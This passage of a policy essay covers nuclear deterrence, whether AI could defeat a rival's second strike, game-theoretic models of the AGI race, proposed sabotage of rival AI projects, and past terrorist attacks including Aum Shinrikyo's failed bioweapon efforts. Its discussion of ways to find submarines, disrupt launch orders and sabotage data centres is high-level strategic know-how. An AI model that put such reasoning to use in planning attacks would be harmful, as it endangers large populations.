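Weapons that are good for striking first but could not survive an attack make the fear worse. In 1958 the United States was arranging to put Thor and Jupiter missiles in Europe, close enough to the Soviet Union to strike it by surprise but also within easy reach of Soviet weapons. Wohlstetter warned that a force like this could make the Soviets think the Americans intended to attack, even if they did not.

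### Forces that can wait

Bostrom notes that nuclear strategists widely believe both superpowers had a reasonably secure second strike by the mid-1960s. Submarines were especially important because an attacker would have had to find and destroy all of them at nearly the same time. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told 80,000 Hours that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who missed even one submarine would not have won a meaningful victory.

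Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent. The United States also has bombers and missiles in underground silos, while Russia and China have missiles that move around on trucks. For a time, the United States kept some bombers in the air continuously, but this was very expensive and increased the risk of an accident or an unauthorised attack. The drawback of silos was that a country with enough of them to guarantee retaliation might also have enough missiles to destroy the other country's force in a first strike.

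A country can also save its silo-based missiles from destruction by firing them before the enemy's missiles arrive, which strategists call launch on warning. It must detect the attack, decide and fire within half an hour or less, and it relies on the warning being correct. The United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Critics of this option fear that a president could start a nuclear war by acting on a false warning. Supporters reply that a president can always wait for better information and would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

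A government whose submarines would survive an attack can retaliate hours or days later, so a slow reaction does not undermine its threat. This is the main difference between nuclear deterrence and police protection, which requires police to arrive before the damage is done.

Deterrence is also expensive. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would spend $946 billion over ten years on operating and modernising its nuclear forces, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Governments also take cheaper precautions against a war nobody wants, including crisis hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. Some members of Congress have proposed more such measures since New START, the treaty that reduced US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear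 Risk Reduction* (2026).

Nobody knows how much of the peace since 1945 is due to deterrence. Some scholars think the world needed a good deal of luck to avoid nuclear war.

### When striking first is safe

Bostrom imagines a Cold War without secure retaliation, in which missile submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are easier to destroy from a distance, and missile launches are very hard to detect. Neither hiding weapons nor launching on warning would then work. The side that attacked first would come through almost unharmed, or at least expect to, since war planners at the time mostly ignored the possibility that smoke from burning cities would cool the climate.

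Bostrom calls this "safe first strike" a Type-2a vulnerability, meaning that powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it. Fear of being attacked first may be enough to motivate them, even if they are not unusually cruel or reckless. He adds that the incentive would be stronger if a large nuclear attack also brought economic gains.

David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a simple formula for when a first strike is worthwhile. Let p now stand for the chance that the strike destroys the rival's arsenal before it can retaliate. Let V be the value of winning, D the cost of nuclear war if the strike fails, and I the cost of attacking, which the attacker pays either way. The expected gain from attacking is then

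pV − (1 − p)D − I

If keeping the peace is worth zero, the attacker breaks even when

V = (I + (1 − p)D) / p

The next table shows how large the prize has to be when attacking costs 10.

| Chance of disarming the rival | Prize needed if nuclear war costs 1,000 | Prize needed if nuclear war costs 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,100 | 18,100 |
| 50% | 1,020 | 2,020 |
| 90% | 122 | 233 |
| 95% | 63 | 116 |
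| 99% | 20 | 30 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 |

When the chance of disarming the rival is 50 per cent, nearly all of the 1,020 prize needed comes from the fear of retaliation. At 95 per cent, the prize needed falls to about 63. At 100 per cent, which is close to Bostrom's imagined Cold War, the harm from nuclear war no longer matters to the attacker, because the attacker does not expect to suffer it.

These numbers assume that waiting is safe, but the rival might attack first and inflict a loss of 1,000. A government with a 95 per cent chance of disarming the rival would break even on an attack with no prize if it put that risk at 6 per cent. With a 50 per cent chance of disarming the rival, it would have to put the risk at 51 per cent. A secure second strike therefore also makes governments less likely to attack out of fear. No government could measure these quantities precisely, but it could still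 see that a nearly perfect first strike is far more tempting than an uncertain one.

### Would the threat of retaliation deter a lone attacker?

Deterring a government this way requires that the retaliatory force can survive the first blow, and that the government can be identified, has something to lose, and is rational enough to respond to the threat. It also helps that there are few such governments. A lone attacker may meet some of these conditions but not others.

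Satellites can see where a ballistic missile was launched, but it may be unclear who released a disease or a malicious program. Investigators might still find the attacker through purchases, messages or acquaintances, perhaps years later. Some attackers will identify themselves because they want credit for a political cause. For those who hope to stay hidden, the formula still works if p is the chance of escaping punishment and D is how much the attacker would mind it. With the same numbers as before, raising the chance of escape from 50 to 95 per cent cuts the prize needed to tempt him from 1,020 to about 63. Anonymity can therefore weaken deterrence against an individual, as the ability to launch a disarming strike does against a state.

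Most individuals have something to lose. An extortionist, for example, has to stay alive and free to enjoy the money. But someone in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual may be indifferent to punishment, in which case D is zero and a prize of 20 is enough when the chance of escape is 50 per cent.

The harm anyone can threaten to do to one person is also limited. A court can do little more to someone who has killed a million people than to someone who has killed one. Nuclear retaliation can be much worse because it also kills millions of people who had no part in the decision to attack. A government could not decently threaten a lone attacker's neighbours in the same way, and he might not care if it did.

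Deterrence works only if the attacker understands the threat and lets it influence him, though he need not be perfectly rational. Some would-be mass murderers plan carefully and might respond to a threat, while others have delusions that no threat could overcome. National leaders are not entirely reliable either. Knight-Boyle mentions Richard Nixon's heavy drinking and erratic behaviour before his resignation, and a president can order a nuclear strike even if every adviser in the room objects. Still, other people usually have years to judge a politician before he gains that power, and he needs officers to carry out his orders. If AI gave a million people the means of mass destruction and the threat of punishment deterred all but ten of them, nobody would have chosen those ten, and they would not need anyone else to carry out an attack.

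Deterrence is also easier to manage because few states have nuclear weapons. American planners prepare options against particular targets and revise them when, for example, Russia dismantles a missile silo. Governments can study one another's leaders and call them in a crisis. They could not do this with a million strangers, most of whom would never think of attacking anyone.

Seth Herd notes in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that only nine states have nuclear weapons, which is too few for their record to show much. Even if all nine had been armed since the end of the Second World War, they would have only about 730 country-years without a nuclear attack. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking in any year, the chance of no attacks in that time would still be about 48 per cent. A thousand individuals with the same restraint would average one attack a year.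 The nuclear record therefore cannot show that it would be safe for thousands of people to have comparable power, even if they were as cautious as governments. Herd thought that a few governments with very powerful AI systems might coexist, but not indefinitely unless they found new ways to cooperate.

Of the conditions for deterrence, the survival of the retaliatory force is the one most likely to hold against a lone attacker. Nuclear missiles are no use against someone living in the country that owns them, so retaliation would fall to the police and courts. He would usually have no way to eliminate all of them, and most would probably survive even an attack that killed millions. But to deter him, they must also be able to find him, and he must fear what they would do.

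Governments can threaten other governments that arm or shelter such a person, since those governments have territory and other things to lose. The threat gives those governments a reason to police their citizens more carefully. But they may still not find an attacker in time, and the threat has little force if the attacker lives in the country he wants to destroy.

### A race with no second strike

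Tan's paper uses the nuclear formula only as a comparison. Its main subject is rivals racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He claims that this race has no second strike, because the winner's AGI would either work as intended and let the winner dominate the loser completely, or fail and ruin both. The loser therefore cannot deter the winner by threatening to retaliate.

In his model, two identical rivals decide whether to deploy AGI first. Here p is the chance that the system is safe, V is its value if it is, and D is the loss that each rival suffers if it is not. The first to deploy also pays a cost, I. If the second receives a share S of the value, the expected payoffs are:

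First to deploy: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Second: SpV − (1 − p)D

Each rival wants to be first if that payoff is larger. The possible catastrophe reduces both payoffs by the same amount, so it cancels out of the comparison. The rivals are indifferent between going first and second when

V = I / ((1 − 2S)p)

With a cost of 10, a 50 per cent chance of safety and no share for the loser, each rival would rather go first once AGI is worth more than 20, whether a catastrophe would cost 1,000 or a million. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, deploying AGI brings an expected gain only once AGI is worth more than 1,020, the same threshold as in the nuclear case. Between 20 and 1,020, a range Tan calls the "suicide region", each rival would deploy AGI even though it expected to lose by it, because it would expect to lose more if the other went first.

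This result depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the rival who finished second received half the value, neither would gain by hurrying. The result also depends on both rivals suffering equally from a catastrophe. Tan thinks more than two rivals would not change the result, since the loss would still cancel out between any two of them, but he leaves a full analysis to later work.

The model's most questionable assumption is that the risk of catastrophe is the same whether a rival goes first or lets the other go first. If one rival's restraint persuaded the other to hold back, or gave both more time for safety tests, the size of the catastrophe would matter again. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), which Tan discusses, finds that cooperation can be stable when the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of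 being first. Tan replies that the paper considers rivals who have yet to decide whether to race, while his are already racing. His conclusion therefore applies when governments and companies have already failed to restrain one another, and it does not show that they must fail.

His model also doesn't describe someone who wants to destroy civilisation, because that person would not count a catastrophe as a loss. The model is more relevant to governments, but a government that lost the race might still have nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy argued in the 80,000 Hours interview that as long as nuclear deterrence holds, even a large lead in AI will not necessarily let one state dominate another. The winner could take everything only if its AI could also stop the loser's submarines, mobile launchers and other nuclear forces from retaliating.

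## Whether AI could defeat the second strike itself

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed by 80,000 Hours alongside Sam Winter-Levy, described three ways a state could take away a rival's second strike. It could destroy all its rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a splendid first strike, stop launch orders from reaching the crews, or build missile defences strong enough to stop whatever the rival fired back. If a lead in AI made any of these possible, or some combination of them, one state could attack another and nobody could stop or punish it.

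Companies build the most capable AI systems, but they own no missiles or warships. A company with a large lead would have to win over a government, rely on cyberattacks, or build weapons on a scale that its own government would probably notice. The published analysis is mostly about states, usually the United States, Russia and China.

### Finding every submarine

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks radar. Navies have to listen for them instead, but only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the ocean distorts it and adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. An attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean.

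AI could help an attacker find submarines by combining clues that are too faint to use separately. A steel hull disturbs the magnetic field around it, and a moving submarine can leave a slight wake on the surface that radar satellites might detect. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) adds that satellites carrying lasers could find even a stationary submarine down to a depth of about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. He thinks satellites would detect submarines only occasionally, so the attacker would also need underwater drones to follow them.

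Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that drones and sensors will make the oceans transparent enough to defeat a second strike from submarines. The drones would have to be quiet, stay at sea for a long time on small batteries, and report what they found through water that blocks most signals. Monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which must pass through known narrow waters, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI.

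The side hiding its submarines can also respond by jamming sensors or playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China generally keep their submarines near home, where they are easier to protect. Tom Stefanick, in a study that Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

Concealment has failed before, though. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open ocean. But the Navy never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

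### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China can hide their truck-mounted missiles under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them at night or under cloud. AI seems better suited to finding these missiles than submarines. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and photographs from military parades could help train software to recognise the trucks.

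In most unclassified models, the attacker bombards the whole area where a launcher might be with nuclear warheads, so it does not need an exact position. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour across open country could be anywhere within about 2,800 square kilometres half an hour after a satellite saw it, but within only about 80 square kilometres after five minutes. Faster analysis therefore saves the attacker many warheads. But the attacker also has to send the position to its forces and wait for their weapons to arrive, and Horowitz points out that the launcher keeps moving in the meantime.

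Some countermeasures are simple. Drivers of mobile missile launchers can go faster, and doubling their speed quadruples the area an attacker must search. A government can hang netting over roads or send out decoy trucks, and in a crisis it could attack satellites to create gaps in their coverage. Netting and decoys do not require AI as good as the attacker's.

Rose Gottemoeller, the former chief US negotiator of New START, was less confident that states could keep hiding their weapons. In *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021), she observed that commercial satellites could already visit the same place several times a day and see through cloud and darkness. She expected AI analysis of their images to expose mobile launchers in the foreseeable future, and thought new quantum sensors might expose submarines within 20 to 25 years. But she also thought hitting a large moving force in real time would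 be extraordinarily difficult. AI helps more with finding weapons than with destroying them.

Everyone knows where missile silos are, but an attacker needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Silo crews can also fire faster than any others, so the attacker would have to strike before the other side could launch on warning. Pimpale notes that a missile fired from a submarine on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. He doubts that AI could take over a warning system outright, but thinks it could find software flaws that would let an attacker confuse or delay one.

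### Cutting off the order to retaliate

The United States commands its nuclear forces through more than 150 separate systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. AI would make little difference to those because the difficulty is destroying them, and even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not be enough.

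Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help defeat a second strike, and also the hardest to assess. Even delaying the response could help, by giving the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers. But the attacker would probably need access to the rival's networks for a long time beforehand, and if the rival discovered that access, it might think a nuclear attack was about to begin. The attacker also could not rehearse on the real networks, and any model of them would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the most closely guarded systems in the world.

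Hackers would find little to attack in nuclear weapons themselves. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that the first bombs contained no computing equipment, that long-range missiles can run on 1950s technology, and that American weapons are not connected to a network. They think the systems that transmit launch orders are a more likely target.

A country might still retaliate even if no orders came from its capital. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", which may contain the prime minister's instructions to retaliate if the commander concludes that Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. According to most accounts that Horowitz reviews, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. Historians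 disagree about whether it was ever fully in service.

### Stopping the missiles that survive

Missile defences have less than half an hour to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles flying at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. AI could help predict a missile's path and tell warheads from decoys. However, it would have to learn what the decoys look like, and rivals could hide that information or stage misleading missile tests.

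Even a perfect missile defense would leave other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. A government could also smuggle weapons into a rival's territory before a war.

### How complete the attack would have to be

An attacker would have to succeed against all of these forces within minutes or hours. Suppose that a rival has ten submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, and that the attacker's chance of destroying each one does not depend on what happens to the others.

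| Chance of destroying each target | All 10 submarines | All 100 launchers | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 90% |

The results for different launchers would probably be correlated. An AI system that recognised one launcher reliably might recognise them all, which would make complete success more likely than the table shows. But a decoy that fooled the system once might also fool it everywhere, and the attacker could not find out which was the case without launching the attack.

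Scholars disagree about whether destroying nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons would achieve anything. According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. Against a rival with 400 warheads, a strike that destroyed 90 per cent would leave 40, and one that destroyed 95 per cent would leave 20, enough to hit 20 cities. If missile defences had a 96 per cent chance of stopping each of those 20, the chance that at least one got through would still be about 56 per cent.

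The other school favors damage limitation, which has long been US policy. Its supporters think there is an enormous difference between losing two cities and losing 20, so weapons that can destroy most of a rival's arsenal are worth having. They also think a rival who knows the US has such weapons will take American threats more seriously. Technology cannot settle the disagreement, because what counts as unacceptable damage depends on the leader and on what is at stake. A president who would never accept the loss of 20 cities in peacetime might accept it if he believed a full attack was coming anyway.

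A leader considering a first strike would also have to trust the AI system. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty would believe it and risk the country on it. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. For all these reasons, Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive, as long as states have time to adapt.

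### Whether a large lead would wear deterrence down

They do not assume that states will have that time. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI gives one state an advantage with how fast other states can protect their forces. If the advantage grows faster, there may be dangerous periods in which a first strike looks feasible. The state that is behind would notice a rival filling the ocean with sensors or building an enormous missile shield, but it might not notice that the rival had become much better at analysing data it already collected. Mobile launchers are probably more exposed to this kind of hidden progress than submarines.

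Nuclear forces change slowly. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that construction of America's new missile submarine, the first of the Columbia class, began in 2020 and should end in 2031. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take ten years. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that if automation made AI research ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into one year. If military technology accelerated similarly, a submarine could be out of date before it was launched.

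Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different ways to retaliate, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all, but they admit this could start a destabilising arms race. States could put up netting and build decoys much faster than they could build submarines. The danger of a sudden lead depends partly on whether such cheap measures would work against much better AI, which nobody has been able to test.

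Pimpale argues that cost, rather than physics, has kept a disarming strike out of reach. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of adding a weapon with the price the other side pays to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the side building the shield cannot keep up. He thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the leading state's military hardware costs about tenfold by doing most of the design, engineering and paperwork. If interceptors cost $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the side with the shield would have the advantage. The lagging state could add silos and submarines, but each one might cost more than the weapons needed to defeat it.

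Pimpale's figures support a weaker conclusion. A tenfold saving would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold saving. Even a tenfold saving looks ambitious, judging by the accounts of the two rocket companies he examines, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. The direct cost of what they sell, including materials and factory work, makes up 31 to 51 per cent of their spending. If AI did everything else for nothing, their total costs would fall to between about a third and a half of their current level. Pimpale expects AI to reduce direct costs too, since they include engineering work and overpriced components, but these costs would have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent to reach a tenfold saving. Cheaper interceptors could still matter, because a rich state might pay for a shield even if stopping a missile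 cost as much as building one, or more.

All this assumes that one state gets far ahead and stays there. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that this will be easy. A slightly better AI system may give no decisive advantage over a rival with the previous version, so the leader may need to be many steps ahead. Rivals can narrow the gap by training their own systems on the leader's outputs or by stealing its models, and companies cannot currently prevent a determined state from stealing them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that AI could still produce a large lead if each system helped to build a much better one and the gains did not soon diminish.

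A state with a large lead in AI could also gain much without defeating anyone's second strike. Goldstein and Salib expect it to win more proxy wars, because its rivals could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a conflict that did not endanger their survival. For example, the United States did not threaten Russia with nuclear weapons to stop the invasion of Ukraine.

### States that stop trusting their second strike

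A government may act on the fear that its weapons are vulnerable long before they really are. It might build more warheads, put its forces on higher alert or let more officers order a launch. Winter-Levy warns that such measures protect the second strike but make accidents more likely. Goldstein and Salib suggest that some governments might go further and rig their missiles to launch automatically unless somebody kept sending a coded signal to stop them. A weak state could also threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory to cause a nuclear winter, which no missile defence could prevent.

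Gottemoeller imagined that the major nuclear powers would all lose the ability to hide their nuclear forces at about the same time, which she called "transparency parity". Every force would then have to stand on high alert, since it might not survive an attack. She suggested that this shared vulnerability could be stabilising. That seems optimistic, since weapons that cannot survive an attack produce the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. Gottemoeller recommended negotiations, perhaps beginning with a promise not to target one another's retaliatory forces.

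Horowitz expects confidence in the second strike to matter most in decisions about automation. A government that fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes of an attack has more reason to let a machine assess warnings than one that can wait. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be especially tempted to automate, and that Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons may have a similar cause.

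In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported a malfunction. An AI system might make a similar mistake, since it would have to learn from simulated attacks, and the officer on duty might trust it too much to object. Horowitz expects this danger to be greatest while a technology is new and people overestimate it. Later, they may trust it too little and ignore a good system that could have given them more time to recognise a false alarm.

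He offers this as a theory because there is hardly any evidence yet of how armies will use AI with nuclear weapons. It covers only AI built for particular tasks, not AGI. But it shows how a lead in AI could help cause a nuclear war that the leading state never intended.

### Sabotaging a rival's AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual work, before it can threaten them. A state that builds it endangers its rivals whether it loses control of the system or uses it to dominate them. They argue that a state expecting sabotage would have less reason to try. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and think the leading AI powers are already in it.

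Sabotage could begin with spying and covert interference in the training of an AI system. If that failed, a state could escalate to overt cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres or their power plants, and then to a wider war. To keep the conflict small, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear in advance which actions would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services.

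MAIM's name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, but it relies mainly on deterrence by denial. States would have to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, so they would again depend on reacting in time.

Recognising a project that could lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI) may be harder than finding its data centres. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the case of China watching the United States. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American projects closely. But many influential people in China appear to doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence, so China might misjudge the importance of what its spies see. A sudden breakthrough could also leave too little time to respond, though Delaney argues that AI has so far improved fairly steadily and that even a rapid acceleration would probably take months or years.

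Deciding when to act is difficult because a state can add computing power and automate its research gradually, without crossing a line as obvious as a nuclear explosion. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia, for example, does not know exactly which aircraft NATO would shoot down, but it would probably send more if it knew that NATO would never fire. China could also show what it would not tolerate by starting with small attacks.

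This second answer fits badly with covert sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training an AI system is unpredictable enough for many cyberattacks to go unnoticed, which makes them less likely to provoke a crisis. But if the Americans thought a failed training run was bad luck, they would not learn that they had crossed a line. A saboteur who wants to send a warning has to let the victim know what happened, and the victim may then retaliate.

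Fear of that retaliation could stop China from acting, especially with missiles. The United States might treat an attack on its data centres as an attack on its economy and armed forces. Generous and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how states would respond, or whether AI companies and their scientists would be lawful targets. Delaney thinks that gradual escalation would leave time to negotiate, and that China might offer to slow its own AI development in return, but he acknowledges that American leaders might be unwilling to look weak.

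The decision is harder still because it depends on whether China's nuclear second strike would survive American superintelligence. If China expected it to survive, it would have less reason to risk a war to prevent that superintelligence. The danger of a preventive war is greatest if China believes, rightly or wrongly, that American AI will soon be able to disarm it, because it would then have a strong reason to attack while it could still retaliate.

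Sabotage may also fail. The United States could spread its AI training across many sites or move it underground. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build, that the whole project would cost several hundred billion dollars, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. These obstacles would probably keep the threat of sabotage credible for some years. Pimpale warns that sabotage works only if it comes early, because a state with a large enough lead will already have trained the AI it needs.

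Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three happen. The result would be 15 per cent if each estimate were ten percentage points lower, and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher. These are personal judgements, but they show that someone can think each step more likely than not and still expect MAIM to fail.

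MAIM also requires a large, expensive project that rivals can find and its owner wants to keep. It does little against a small group running an open-weight model on a few machines, because there is no large data centre to threaten. For terrorists and other rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose restricting access to advanced chips and dangerous models.

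## What individuals and small groups have done so far

Small groups without missiles or data centres have attacked large societies many times, but none has come close to destroying one. According to Statista, the deadliest terrorist attack between 1970 and January 2024 was the hijackings of 11 September 2001, which killed 2,977 people. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilisation is about 1.2 billion deaths, roughly 400,000 times as many.

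In many of the worst attacks, the killing was over, or nearly over, before anyone could interfere. The toll stayed low for other reasons, so it doesn't show that societies are good at stopping attackers.

### Six attacks

The deaths in this table do not include the attackers.

| Attack | Deaths | How long it took | When others noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo underground, 1995 | 13 | Minutes to release the gas, over an hour of exposure | Within minutes, as passengers fell ill | Staff removed the poison and closed stations |
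| September 2001 hijackings | 2,977 | Under two hours | Within minutes, but few understood the plan until the second crash | Three planes hit their targets; passengers stopped the fourth |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 | Two mailings three weeks apart | 16 days after the first postmark | The letters stopped; doctors gave antibiotics |
| Germanwings flight 9525, 2015 | 149 | About 10 minutes | Within minutes | The plane crashed |
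| Nice lorry attack, 2016 | 86 | Under 5 minutes | At once | Police shot the driver |
| Las Vegas shooting, 2017 | 60 | About 10 minutes | At once | The gunman stopped and killed himself |

In Nice, a driver drove well over a kilometre through a crowd before police killed him. In Las Vegas, a man fired on a concert from the 32nd floor of a hotel. The first officers reached his floor shortly after he stopped shooting. Police broke into his room about an hour later and found him dead.

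On the Germanwings flight, the co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and put the plane into a descent. Air traffic controllers noticed the descent and called him repeatedly, while the captain hammered on the door. They had detected the danger in time, but nobody could get in because airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after 2001 to keep hijackers out.

The official commission on the September 2001 attacks found that the US military had nine minutes' warning before the first crash and no warning before the other three. Passengers on the fourth plane, United Airlines Flight 93, reacted faster. The hijackers took over at 9.28 a.m., and people on board soon learned by telephone that other planes had hit the World Trade Center. They voted to fight back and began at 9.57. Six minutes later the hijackers crashed the plane in a Pennsylvania field, about 20 minutes' flying time from Washington.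 All 40 passengers and crew died, but the plane never reached its target. The military heard about the hijacking four minutes after the crash.

Earlier hijackers had usually wanted hostages, so passengers had good reason to sit still. The September 11 hijackers needed passengers to keep doing so, and their plan stopped working a little over an hour after the first crash, once passengers knew what it was.

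In Tokyo, members of the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on five trains during the morning rush hour. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (Zanders, 2016). People were slow to recognise the poison, and one contaminated train stayed in service for more than an hour.

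The authorities had a much longer warning, nearly nine months before the Tokyo attack. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* records an earlier sarin attack in Matsumoto in June 1994, which killed seven people. Newspapers linked the sect to it, but the sect denied involvement. Disputes over jurisdiction and a reluctance to investigate a religious organisation slowed the police. They raided the sect's premises two days after the Tokyo attack.

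The anthrax letters also went undetected at first. The first batch went out in September 2001, and doctors diagnosed the first case on 4 October. Detection did not prevent a second batch, postmarked 9 October, but it allowed doctors to offer antibiotics to about 10,000 people who might have inhaled the bacteria. The US Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, an army anthrax researcher, had sent the letters alone. He had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from.

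In the first section's notation, R was often longer than the attack. D(R) is then all the damage the attacker is able to do, and it stayed below L because the attackers could not do enough damage to reach it. Threats of punishment would have done little to deter them, since the attackers in Nice, Las Vegas, the Germanwings cockpit and the September 11 hijackings all died, and most clearly meant to.

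Reacting to an attack did more to prevent the next one. Aum members who were still free planted a cyanide device at a Tokyo station in May 1995, but people there put out the fire before the gas could kill anyone, and police arrested the sect's leader later that month. In December 2001, passengers and crew overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb in his shoe on a flight to Miami. A society that loses a few dozen or even a few thousand people can learn from the attack and make it harder to repeat, but that doesn't help if the first attack is catastrophic.

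### What kept the death tolls down

The men who attacked alone in Nice, Las Vegas and the Germanwings cockpit could each kill only people within reach. The driver had to steer at his victims, the gunman had to keep firing, and the pilot had one aircraft. None of their weapons could keep killing after the attacker stopped, or spread from person to person as an infectious disease can. Anthrax is caused by bacteria, but it hardly ever spreads between people, so the anthrax letters harmed only people who came into contact with them or with other contaminated mail.

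The letters may also have killed only five people because the sender did not want to kill many. Some of them told the reader to take penicillin, which someone trying to kill as many people as possible would be unlikely to do. If the Justice Department was right that Ivins sent them, the sender was one of the few people in the country with both the skill and the material. His case would then fit Amodei's suggestion that people with such skills rarely want mass death, though one case cannot establish it.

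The September 11 hijackers killed far more people, but there were 19 of them, with money and training, and a group that size gives investigators more chances to stop it. In August 2001, an immigration inspector at Orlando airport refused entry to a man the 9/11 Commission later identified as a probable hijacker. Flight 93 had four hijackers, while each of the other planes had five. The inspector had weakened the attack without knowing about it, though no one can say whether a fifth hijacker would have held off the passengers.

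Recent figures suggest that attackers who plot together are at a disadvantage. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index Briefing 2026* (2026) reports that lone attackers carried out 93 per cent of fatal terrorist attacks in the West over the previous five years and were three times more likely to succeed than groups of two or more. According to the institute's website, Vision of Humanity, people with few or no links to an organisation are much harder to detect.

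Individuals and small groups have not killed many people so far. Terrorists killed 57 people in the West in 2025, even after a rise of 280 per cent, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's press release, *Global Terrorism Falls to a Decade Low but Western Fatalities Surge* (2026). Worldwide, the institute counted 5,582 deaths in 2,944 incidents, fewer than two deaths each. Terrorists who recruit helpers can carry out larger attacks than they could alone, but they are also more likely to be discovered.

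### Why Aum Shinrikyo did not kill more people

Aum is the hardest case to explain by a lack of means. At its peak the sect had tens of thousands of members, including scientists and engineers, and its wealth was estimated at $1.5 billion. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, preached an approaching apocalypse. The sect killed dissidents and kidnapped people who tried to leave, which may be why so few members went to the police.

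Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*, members sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases and government buildings in 1990, but the toxin was so crudely made that it was harmless, and nobody noticed the attacks. In 1993 they released anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood. Residents complained about the smell, and some pets and birds died, but no people fell ill.

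Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took this as a sign that mass-casualty bioterrorism is very demanding, since resources, dedicated staff and strong motivation had not been enough. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led a study of the sect, put more emphasis on practical experience. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (CNAS, 2011), the Center for a New American Security's account of the study's launch. A trained chemist, by contrast, could follow a recipe. Danzig also noted that the sect's chief biologist had trained with viruses, while the programme mostly used bacteria.

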